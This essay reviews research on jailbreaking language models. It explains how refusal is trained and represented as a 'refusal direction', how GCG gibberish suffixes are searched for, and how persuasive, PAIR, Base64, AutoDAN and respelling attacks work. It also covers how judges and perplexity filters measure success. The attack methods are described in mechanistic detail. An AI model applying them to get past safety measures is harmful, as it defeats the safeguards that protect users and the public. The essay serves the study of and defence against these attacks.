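# Gibberish suffixes and persuasive prompts: do they jailbreak language models through the same weakness?

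## How a model learns to refuse, and what a jailbreak changes

A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that makes a language model carry out a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks are fluent text, such as a role-play or a persuasive argument. Others are gibberish suffixes, which are strings of seeming nonsense that an automated search finds and the attacker adds after the request. The best-known suffixes come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 search method. Both kinds of jailbreak work on many of the same models, but it is harder to tell whether they work for the same reason. The answer depends on what refusal is inside a language model and how the model learned it.

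*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early attempt to explain jailbreaks, uses a mild example: "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?" GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, refused to answer, but both answered after the researchers altered the prompt. The models had not changed, so they had the same information about tools in both cases.

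### From predicting text to refusing

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a probability for each possible next token given the tokens so far, $p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$. To generate any answer, including a refusal, the software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

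Developers begin with pretraining, in which they adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting text from a very large sample of the web. This produces a base model, which has picked up a great deal about tools and road signs but is not yet an assistant. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a base model will probably follow a question with another question, since questions often come in lists. It also has no habit of refusing.

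A second stage turns this text predictor into an assistant. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people would rate highly; and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Instruction tuning uses such methods to make the model do what the user asks, and safety training uses them to make it decline harmful requests. The same weights therefore carry the results of training for prediction, obedience and refusal, and all three affect how the model responds to the stop-sign question.

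Safety training can be small compared with the training that precedes it. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes an open model, RealSafe-R1-7B, that was safety-trained on about 15,000 examples, roughly 10,000 plainly harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreak prompts. Commercial developers may well use far more. Safety training still has a large effect on behaviour. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to two base models and their safety-trained versions, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, and the safety-trained version never did. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%.

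The training had mostly changed the models' opening words. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of each pair of models over the course of a harmful answer, and found the difference concentrated in the first few tokens. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers forced the base models, which had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful answers fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. When they wrote the first few tokens of a harmful answer into the safety-trained models' replies, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

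The safety-trained model therefore still knows how to answer harmful requests. Another of their experiments strongly supports this. They fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Six updates are too few to have taught the model how to do most of what those 330 instructions asked for, but they could have undone a habit of declining.

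These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and refusal does not have to be shallow. Qi and colleagues made it deeper by training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. But *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) still attributes the same limitation to most safety-training methods.

### What counts as success

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt $P$ by submitting a modified prompt $P'$. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. (On a commercial product an attack may also have to get past filters outside the model. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers as layering safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring.)

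The weak point in that definition is the judge. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) could not always reproduce published success rates, in part because researchers define success differently. Some count any answer that does not explicitly refuse, some require a real attempt at the task, and some require that the answer fulfil the harmful purpose. An answer can easily meet the first standard and fail the last. Arditi and colleagues switched off a Llama 3 model's refusals and asked it for proof that the Earth is flat. It began "I'm happy to help!" and then explained that the Earth is round. A Qwen model said that it could not help with a break-in, but then outlined the steps. *GPTFUZZER* (2023) uses the term "partial refusal" for an answer that takes on the role the prompt assigns, such as a hacker, but declines in that role to teach hacking. If a reply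 to the stop-sign question began "Sure!" and then suggested calling the roads department, a judge who read only the first word would wrongly count it as a successful jailbreak.

The most common simple test of whether a jailbreak worked searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. Because this takes little time and compute, *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) could apply a list of 30 phrases to about 215,000 responses, with a language model as a second judge. Studies of a model's internals often use an even faster test, which measures only the probability of a typical first token of a refusal, such as "I". *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this test can fail because some successful jailbreaks also produce answers that begin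 with "I".

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice matters. The researchers ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests per model, and scored the results with three judges. The table gives the averages over the 150 cases for GCG suffixes, persuasive prompts, and translation into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic.

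| Judge | GCG suffix | Persuasive prompt | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the answer | 66.0% | 62.0% | 96.0% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 21.3% | 6.7% | 62.7% |
| Language model scoring refusal, specificity and convincingness | 26.7% | 52.7% | 2.7% |

Translation ranges from the best attack to nearly useless, depending on how the answers are scored. The researchers read 50 answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Gibberish and persuasion score about the same under the phrase search, but gibberish scores higher under the classifier and persuasion scores twice as high under the rubric. Part of the gap under the rubric may be an artefact, because each persuasive attack was scored on the best of five attempts and each suffix got only one.

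The rubric is probably the most trustworthy row. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels on 400 answers. A judge that breaks the request into sub-questions agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time. StrongREJECT, whose scoring instructions Nguyen and colleagues borrowed, came second with 89.5%. Judges that ask a language model for a single overall verdict did worse. But Nguyen and colleagues did not check their own version against human labels.

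Repeated attempts, and harmful answers that a model gives even without an attack, can also inflate a success rate. An attack that works 1% of the time on each independent attempt has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times without a jailbreak. Under the rubric, half the requests drew a harmful answer at least once, though none had in single attempts. Across eight open models, Maple and colleagues measured 11.08% unsafe answers to plain requests and 18.65% under attack, so the rate without an attack was already more than half the rate under attack. Their judge also flagged 37.9% of the safe answers in its calibration set as unsafe. The error rate must have been lower across the benchmark, since false flags alone would otherwise have pushed the total well above 18.65%, but it still suggests caution about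 small differences between attacks.

### Inside the model

To find out why an attack works, researchers look at what the model computes between reading the prompt and writing the answer. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B). A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. In each layer, attention first adds information from other tokens, after calculating how much weight to give each one. A second component then processes each token's vector on its own and adds the result.

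In these models, attention at each token covers only that token and earlier ones. In the stop-sign question, the activation at "cut" can reflect the preceding words, "What tools do I need to", but not the sign mentioned later. Only positions at or after the end of the request can reflect all of it. In a chat model, these always include a few fixed formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. These assistant-start tokens are the last ones the model processes before it begins its answer.

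*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained on activations, can cleanly separate harmful from harmless material using the activations at these tokens. This held in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and other model families. Tampering with the format also weakens refusal. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), leaving out the tags that mark whose turn it is raised the attack success rate from 12.18% to 22.31% on a Llama model and from 17.69% to 48.75% on a Qwen model. The rise on Gemma was smaller, from 11.56% to 17.81%.

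An activation with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers think that models represent a concept as a direction in this space, and that the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. If so, researchers can test what a direction does by pushing activations along it, or by setting their component along it to zero.

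### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues did this for refusal in 2024, and much of the later work on jailbreaks builds on their experiment. They took 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each, they recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

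This gives one candidate vector for every layer and every assistant-start token. They kept the candidate whose removal reduced refusals the most, provided that adding it caused refusals and removing it barely changed the model's behaviour on harmless requests. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might just represent the word "I" at the start of "I cannot".

Then came the two tests. To add the direction, they added $\mathbf{r}$ to the activations at one layer. (Researchers call a vector used in this way a steering vector.) To remove it, they subtracted from every activation $\mathbf{x}$, at every layer, the part that lies along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, which is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length one:

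$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x})$$

Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". When the researchers removed the direction, models stopped refusing harmful requests. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate, measured by searching for refusal phrases, fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of its answers that a separate classifier labeled safe fell from 97% to 15%. Little else changed in the models' performance, with Llama 3 70B scoring 79.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, against 79.9% before, although every model lost a few points on a truthfulness test. The altered Llama 3 8B could still write a standard refusal sentence when asked to, so the researchers had not simply blocked the words.

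They also found the direction in four base models, where it already separated harmful instructions from harmless ones. Safety training seems to have connected this existing distinction to a new behaviour, refusal. This fits well with how few examples the training can need.

The name "refusal direction" may be inaccurate. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead, which matters for explaining jailbreaks. There is also more than one such direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted separate directions for eleven kinds of prompt, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. Cosine similarities between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of the eleven raised refusals in much the same way. Removing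 the safety direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in categories such as incomplete questions. The 2024 result from Arditi and colleagues therefore holds up fairly well for harmful requests. Researchers now routinely test a direction by adding and removing it, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

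To refuse the stop-sign question, the model therefore has to take in the whole request, represent it as harmful, turn that into a tendency to refuse, and start its answer accordingly. A failure at any of these steps could produce the same list of saws. Arditi and colleagues saw one gibberish suffix suppress the refusal direction in one small model, but that does not show which earlier step failed, or whether a role-play would have the same effect. Gibberish suffixes and persuasive prompts both end in compliance, but that alone does not show that they exploit the same weakness.

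## Two kinds of jailbreak and the cases that fit neither

Gibberish suffixes, which are strings of broken words and stray punctuation, are easy to tell from fluent jailbreaks such as a polite argument. But quite a few attacks share some features with each, so the two kinds are not as separate as they look. They also differ in several ways at once, so if a gibberish suffix and a fluent jailbreak work differently, any of those differences could be the reason.

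### How a search arrives at gibberish

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG. The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds filler tokens after it, by default 20 exclamation marks. A search then replaces these tokens one at a time.

Zou and colleagues wanted a suffix that makes the model open its answer by agreeing and repeating the request, as in "Sure, here is how to cut down a stop sign". They did not target a complete harmful answer, because most requests have many possible answers and they wanted one suffix to work for many requests. They did not target the word "Sure" alone, because a suffix could produce it by changing the subject and asking for a joke. They assumed that a model that starts by agreeing will go on to answer the request. This is plausible, since Qi and colleagues got harmful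 answers over half the time by writing the first few tokens of the answer for the model.

Let $x$ be the whole prompt, including the suffix, and let $y_1, \dots, y_H$ be the tokens of the desired opening. The search tries to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}),$$

which falls as the opening becomes more probable. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 positions, there are about 640,000 possible single swaps at each step, too many to try. GCG therefore uses the model's gradient, which gives a rough estimate of how much each swap would lower the loss. It shortlists the most promising tokens for each position, draws a random batch of swaps from the shortlists, runs the model to compute the exact loss for each one, and keeps the best. Then it repeats. A typical run has 500 rounds of 512 candidates, or 256,000 runs of the model.

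The loss does not include the probability of the suffix, so a readable suffix and an unreadable one get the same score if they make the opening equally probable. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) gives this as the reason the resulting suffixes have no concrete meaning. There are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and only a tiny fraction of them are English, so a search that does not select for readability will almost always end in gibberish. Because the gibberish is a by-product of the search, its presence in GCG's suffixes does not show that the attack needs it.

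### Role-play and persuasion

A fluent jailbreak is written in ordinary language. In a role-play, for example, the user asks the model to answer as a character or sets the request inside a story. Someone who wanted help with the stop sign might ask for a scene in which a retired road worker explains the job to an apprentice.

Persuasive prompts instead give the model a reason to comply. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 techniques that people use to persuade each other from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. They grouped these into broader strategies (13 in the text, 15 in the table). Some strategies depend on who is speaking, such as citing an expert or authority. Others depend on the content, such as evidence or a logical argument, or on the audience, such as an appeal to what everyone else does.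 Nine of the techniques are unethical, including threats, false promises and rumours. Each technique has a definition and a harmless example. The example for "logical appeal" is an argument for giving up smoking.

Zeng and colleagues turned the taxonomy into an attack by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on between 100 and 230 examples to rewrite a plain request using a named technique. A language model therefore wrote these persuasive prompts, although the techniques are human ones. With up to ten trials per request, the prompts succeeded over 92% of the time on Llama-2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An answer counted as a success only if a GPT-4 judge gave it the top harmfulness score.

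Zeng and colleagues separate persuasion from role-play because, in their view, role-play treats the model as an instruction follower, while persuasion treats it as a humanlike communicator. I would not rely too heavily on this distinction.

 The taxonomy itself includes storytelling and misrepresentation, which many role-plays also use.

### Measuring how a text reads

Perplexity puts a number on how improbable a language model finds a text. For a sequence of $t$ tokens, it is

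$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

To compute perplexity, we average the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave each token based on the tokens before it, flip the sign, and exponentiate. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens. The table shows this calculation for two orderings of the same four words, using invented probabilities.

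| Sequence | Probability of each token | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| she opened the door | 1/50, 1/50, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/10,000 | 10 |
| door the she opened | 1/1,000, 1/500, 1/10,000, 1/200 | 1/1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000 |

With four tokens, the perplexity is the fourth root of one over the product. Reordering the words raises it a hundredfold.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, ran GCG against a Vicuna model and used GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, to measure the perplexity of the resulting 1,407 prompts. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and all scored above 200 except those that still ended in the exclamation marks GCG starts with. By contrast, 79 jailbreaks written by people scored about as low as regular text. The scores are for whole prompts, including the readable request, so the suffixes alone would generally score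 higher. Alon and Kamfonas did not check which prompts actually worked, so the 90% figure may not hold for successful jailbreaks.

Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of gibberish. The prompts that ended in 20 exclamation marks scored below 18, because repetition is easy to predict. Some ordinary prompts, especially short phrases, code and misspelled English, scored ten times higher than the attacks. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that misspelling the last word of "This film is good" as "goodd" raises the sentence's perplexity under GPT-2 from about 137 to about 1,045. That is in the range of GCG attacks, even though any reader would understand the misspelled sentence.

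Perplexity also depends on the language model used to compute it, and *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) warns that values from different models are not comparable. In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) report perplexities of only 40 to 140 for two automated attacks. One of them, AmpleGCG, is a model trained to produce GCG-style suffixes.

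Averaging over the whole prompt can also hide a suffix. *LatentBreak* (2025) describes attacks that put a fixed template of about 500 tokens before a suffix of about 25. If the template had a perplexity of 10 and the suffix 1,000, the whole prompt would have a perplexity of only about 12. So low perplexity in a long prompt does not rule out a short stretch of gibberish, though high perplexity is still decent evidence that a prompt contains something unusual.

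### Three properties in one label

A GCG suffix comes from a search, while a persuasive prompt is written. The two also differ in how they read, which perplexity roughly measures, and in which part of the prompt turns a refusal into compliance. An experimenter can look for that part by deleting some of the prompt, keeping the harmful request, and checking whether the model refuses again. Deleting a GCG suffix leaves the plain request, which the model would normally refuse. A persuasive rewrite usually has no part that can be deleted this way, because the request is part of the argument.

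These properties need not occur together. If each had just two values, there would be eight possible combinations, and GCG and persuasion would differ on all three properties. A study that compares only those two cannot show which property is responsible for its results. If they leave different traces in a model's activations, the reason might be that the suffix is improbable text, that the search fitted it to one particular model, or just that it comes at the end of the prompt, right before the assistant-start tokens. Testing attacks that have only some of these properties would help to separate these explanations.

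Existing classifications sort jailbreaks by different properties. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks by whether the attacker needs access to the model's internals. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into seven types by mechanism, and separately records whether the attacker works on tokens or on whole prompts. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tags each of 28 jailbreaks with one or more mechanisms, such as encoding, persona or adversarial suffix. Tagging is probably better, since a single attack can combine several mechanisms.

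### Four hard cases

Base64 is a standard way of writing data using 64 printable characters, in which "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=". An attacker can encode a whole request this way, and some models will decode it and answer. Wei and colleagues attribute this to mismatched generalization, meaning that the model can read Base64 but its safety training did not cover it. The encoded request looks like gibberish to people, but the attacker produces it with a fixed rule and doesn't need to search for it.

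The perplexity of Base64 prompts is less clear. *BitBypass* (2025) found high values under several small models and safety classifiers, but *EquaCode* (2025) found values of only about 10 to 13 under three LLaMA models. Differences in the prompts and scoring models could explain the gap. Tokenization might also contribute. If a tokenizer splits Base64 into single characters, even guessing uniformly among the 64 characters gives a perplexity of only 64.

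Base64 also doesn't fit the distinction between jailbreaks that work through a removable piece and those that work through the meaning of the whole prompt. Encoding a request in Base64 changes the form of the whole prompt but keeps the meaning of the plain request, and there is no removable piece that makes the jailbreak succeed.

The readable suffix is almost the reverse of this. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) kept GCG's goal of getting the model to open its reply agreeably, but added the goal of making each new token probable given the text before it. The resulting suffixes had lower perplexity than typical user prompts, even though the method built them from gradients without any example jailbreaks to copy. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) also used search to find suffixes whose perplexity overlaps with that of ordinary instructions.

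An AutoDAN suffix is removable, like a GCG suffix. But Zhu and colleagues noticed that many of their suffixes resemble strategies people use in handwritten jailbreaks, which suggests that they work at least partly through their meaning. If so, a suffix can be removable and still depend on its meaning to work.

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) combines searching with writing. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), Chao, Robey and colleagues had one language model attack another. The attacking model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacking model receives the prompt, answer and score, and tries again. Its instructions suggest logical appeal, authority endorsement or role-play. The first two are also techniques in the persuasion taxonomy.

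PAIR is a search, since feedback from the target guides each revision, but every candidate is written in natural language. It also needs far fewer queries than GCG. With Llama Guard, a safety classifier, as the judge, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna and needed about 10 queries per success, while GCG succeeded on 56% and needed about 256,000. Automated attacks can evidently produce either readable or unreadable prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found the same in a related setting, where attackers hide instructions in material such as emails. One automated attack produced unreadable text and another produced readable text.

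The last case is random respelling. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) altered requests by scrambling letters, changing capitals and adding character noise, while keeping them intelligible. They submitted new variants of each request until one worked. With up to 10,000 variants per request, they succeeded on 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single plain request succeeded 0.6% of the time. They found no pattern that distinguished the successful variants, and when they resubmitted a successful text prompt, it worked only about 30% of the time on average.

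So these prompts succeed partly because of the number of attempts. But the respelling must also help, because 500 respelled attempts succeeded at least 3.5 times as often as 500 unchanged ones on each of three commercial models. It does so without changing the prompt's meaning or adding a separate piece of text. The "goodd" example suggests that these prompts have high perplexity, although people can read them.

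| Attack | How the attacker found it | How it reads | Where its force lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | Search guided by gradients | Gibberish, high perplexity | A removable suffix |
| Role-play or persuasion | Writing, by a person or a model | Fluent, low perplexity | Mostly the meaning of the whole |
| Base64 request | A fixed rule, with no search | Gibberish to people, perplexity disputed | The form of the whole |
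| AutoDAN suffix | Search guided by gradients | Fluent, low perplexity | A removable suffix, probably through its meaning |
| PAIR prompt | Writing, revised through search | Fluent, probably low perplexity | The meaning of the whole |
| Random respelling | Random variation until something works | Legible, probably high perplexity | The form of the whole, plus repeated attempts |

PAIR is the easiest of the four to place, since it differs from ordinary persuasion only in how the attacker arrives at the prompt. The other three mix features of both kinds. AutoDAN is especially useful for comparisons because it uses the same method and position in the prompt as GCG but reads like ordinary prose.

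### What makes a jailbreak "semantic"

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, define the fluent kind more carefully. They call a jailbreak semantic if it is fluent, with a perplexity in the range of ordinary text, and contains no compact run of tokens whose removal would neutralise it. This improves on "fluent" alone because it separates how a prompt reads from which part of it makes the jailbreak work. An AutoDAN suffix, for example, would meet the first condition but not the second.

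Almost no prompt meets the second condition as written, since deleting "stop sign" from a request about cutting one down makes the request harmless. The definition should require that the harmful request survive the deletion. Even then, it is unclear how short a piece has to be to count as compact. Many role-plays consist of a long template followed by the request, and deleting the template leaves a plain request that the model would refuse. The 100 jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues tested include prompts that modify an instruction prefix, and some of these may well have a removable piece at the start.

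Their experiments support the first condition better than the second. A perplexity filter flagged none of their prompts in 3,000 checks, but these checks reused the same 100 prompts across six models and five thresholds. To test the second condition, they deleted the last 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt's tokens, and the attack success rate was 13.16% every time. But deleting from the end cannot reveal a removable piece at the beginning. Four of the six models had also refused all 100 prompts before any deletion, so the test depended mostly on the other two.

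Pratap and colleagues also apply their definition inconsistently. They list PAIR with GCG among "token-level" attacks, which they describe as statistically unusual text with the adversarial content packed into a compact region. The perplexity figure they cite for this comes from Alon and Kamfonas, who tested GCG but not PAIR. PAIR prompts are fluent and usually have no suffix to remove, so most of them should count as semantic under the two-part definition. Chao and colleagues call them semantic, and Xu and colleagues class PAIR as a prompt-level attack. Pratap and colleagues seem to have grouped the attacks by whether a machine generates them, which is not part of their definition. An average over their "token-level" attacks would mix gibberish with fluent text.

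## The off-manifold account

A gibberish suffix is unlike almost anything in a model's training data. One explanation of why it works is that training never settled how the model should behave on such input. The idea comes from research on image classifiers. In 2013, two groups independently showed that changing a picture's pixels too slightly for people to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example.

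A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Nearly every point in that space looks like static. Natural images occupy only a thin region, called the data manifold, because most changes to a photograph just add noise. The exceptions include changes such as a cat turning its head or the light fading. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the images in each class of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures in ten classes, vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions, depending on the estimation method.

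According to the off-manifold account, training constrains a classifier only on and near the manifold. Training never penalises the classifier for giving a strange label to a patch of static, so a small change that moves a cat image off the manifold can make the classifier label it "guacamole".

### Do adversarial images leave the manifold?

To check this, researchers need to know where the manifold is, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built one in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. Their program drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, then shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. The manifold was exactly the set of images the program could draw.

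They attacked classifiers trained on these letters. For each adversarial image $\tilde{x}$, they searched for the closest image $\pi(\tilde{x})$ that the program could have drawn with the same letter and font. This was almost always the original image $x$, so

$$\lVert \tilde{x} - \pi(\tilde{x}) \rVert \approx \lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert.$$

If the attack had moved partly along the manifold, some other drawable image would have been closer to the attacked image than the original was. The attack had therefore left the manifold almost at a right angle. Stutz and colleagues got the same result on handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

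This is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a manifold has 20 dimensions in a space of 3,072, a random step has on average less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold. Random noise is therefore also almost perpendicular to the manifold, as Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) acknowledge in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. An attack that can change any pixel will probably leave the manifold at a steep angle, whether or not leaving it is why the attack works.

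A better test is to keep the attack on the manifold. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained a network on 66 million computer-drawn curves to recognise whether a curve crosses itself. An attack on the pixels cut its accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. They then let the attack change only the settings from which the program draws each curve, so that every attacked image stayed on the manifold. The most effective of the nine attack sizes they tried left accuracy at 94.8%. The remaining mistakes tended to be on curves that people also find hard to judge. In this case, leaving the manifold seems to explain most of the pixel attack's success.

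### The dimpled manifold model

It is still puzzling that such a small step is enough. If the decision boundary, the surface where the network switches from one label to another, lay halfway between images of cats and images of guacamole, an adversarial example would have to move a long way towards the guacamole images.

Shamir and colleagues propose a different picture. Early in training, in what they call the clinging phase, the boundary moves until it lies almost flat along the manifold, just under or over the images. In the slower dimpling phase that follows, the boundary develops shallow dents, so that it passes just below the cats and just above the guacamoles. Every cat then has a vast region directly beneath it that the network labels "guacamole", although nothing there looks like guacamole.

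The sheet can stay nearly flat because the network's confidence changes very steeply perpendicular to the manifold. Suppose a score $s(x)$ is positive for cats and negative for guacamoles. A small step $\delta$ changes the score by about $\nabla s \cdot \delta$. To use invented numbers, if a cat has a score of 1 and the gradient has size 10 perpendicular to the manifold and size 1 along it, the label flips after a step of about 0.1 off the manifold or about 1 along it. An attack that minimizes the size of the step will therefore go off the manifold.

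This also explains why the changes look like noise. A perpendicular step does not go towards real pictures of guacamole, so the change need not look green. When Shamir and colleagues forced their attacks to stay on an approximate manifold, the changes had to be much larger, and they made visual sense. One attack turned a plane into a bird by colouring it and shortening its wings.

The evidence for the two phases is weaker. Shamir and colleagues could observe the sheet forming only in two- and three-dimensional toy problems. On CIFAR-10, they found that the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly at first and then levelled off, as their model predicts, but the distance was already small before training. They also leave open why adversarial changes often fool networks other than the one attacked. This question matters for language models because GCG suffixes also often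 transfer between them.

### Objections from image research

Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found some, although they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, argue that on-manifold examples are the more dangerous kind. When they restricted attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier to the 500 directions in which the training images vary most, accuracy fell from 92% to 12%. It fell to 22% when they used the 500 directions in which the images vary least.

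The 500 directions poorly approximate a curved manifold of about 20 dimensions, so many of the "on-manifold" images may have been off it. The results on adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, are harder to dismiss. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against ordinary attacks kept 50% accuracy against them but only 9% against attacks made with an image generator, which approximates the manifold. A network trained against the generator-made attacks kept 27% accuracy against those and 3% against ordinary ones. The two kinds of attack seem to exploit at least partly different weaknesses.

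A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows where the manifold of natural images is. Kindermans and Staats point out that lenses distort pictures and compression leaves artefacts, so it is often unclear whether a change takes an image off the manifold. They add that defences built on the off-manifold idea have a poor record. Some try to move each input back onto a learned manifold before classifying it. Their failure could mean that the account is wrong or that the learned manifolds were inaccurate.

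Salvatore and colleagues offer a rival explanation based on how much space the network gives each label. They started from random static and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network classified it as, for example, a cat with over 90% confidence. The resulting images spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. If the "cat" region fills nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog is close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were harder to fool. This explanation is compatible with the idea that training neglects the space off the manifold, but it adds that the network assigns labels there with confidence. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) also found that vulnerability depends on dimension, but real images violated key assumptions of the geometric theories, so geometry may not be the full explanation.

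### Carrying the argument over to text

Applied to gibberish suffixes, the off-manifold argument has three premises:

1. Gibberish suffixes are improbable as natural text.
2. Training has not constrained what the model does with such text.
3. A search can find suffixes in this region for which refusal fails.

According to the off-manifold account, the suffixes work because they take the model off the data manifold. But the geometry of image attacks does not carry over directly to text. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot change a token slightly. A 20-token suffix is also visible, unlike the changes to a photograph. For text, a "small step" could mean changing few tokens or leaving the harmful request intact, and GCG arguably does both.

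Text has no angles, so a change to the text itself cannot be "perpendicular". The model's internal vectors do form a space with angles, where the word could mean at right angles to the directions in which natural text varies, but researchers would first have to measure those directions. The metal sheet of the dimpled manifold model could also exist only in this space.

### Is gibberish off the manifold?

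The first premise is right for GCG if the measure is text probability, since GCG prompts usually have very high perplexity. But a misspelled film review can have equally high perplexity, and the web pages that models train on contain plenty of typos, code and broken formatting. Text can therefore be improbable word by word and still be a familiar kind of text that the model processes without trouble.

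The answer is different for token embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer. Every token in a suffix comes from the model's vocabulary, so it has the same embedding it would have in an ordinary sentence, and only the combination of tokens is unusual.

Token embeddings may not even form a manifold. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, counted how many tokens lie within a given distance of each token. On a smooth manifold of dimension $d$, this count should grow roughly as the distance to the power $d$, which gives a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. In all four models they tested, including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the slope changed abruptly around some tokens. In Pythia 6.9B, nearly all of these irregular tokens were word fragments or short strings with little meaning on their own. Robinson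 and colleagues argue that models respond less stably to prompts containing such tokens. This would be relevant to GCG suffixes, which are full of fragments, but their argument is geometric and does not involve jailbreaks.

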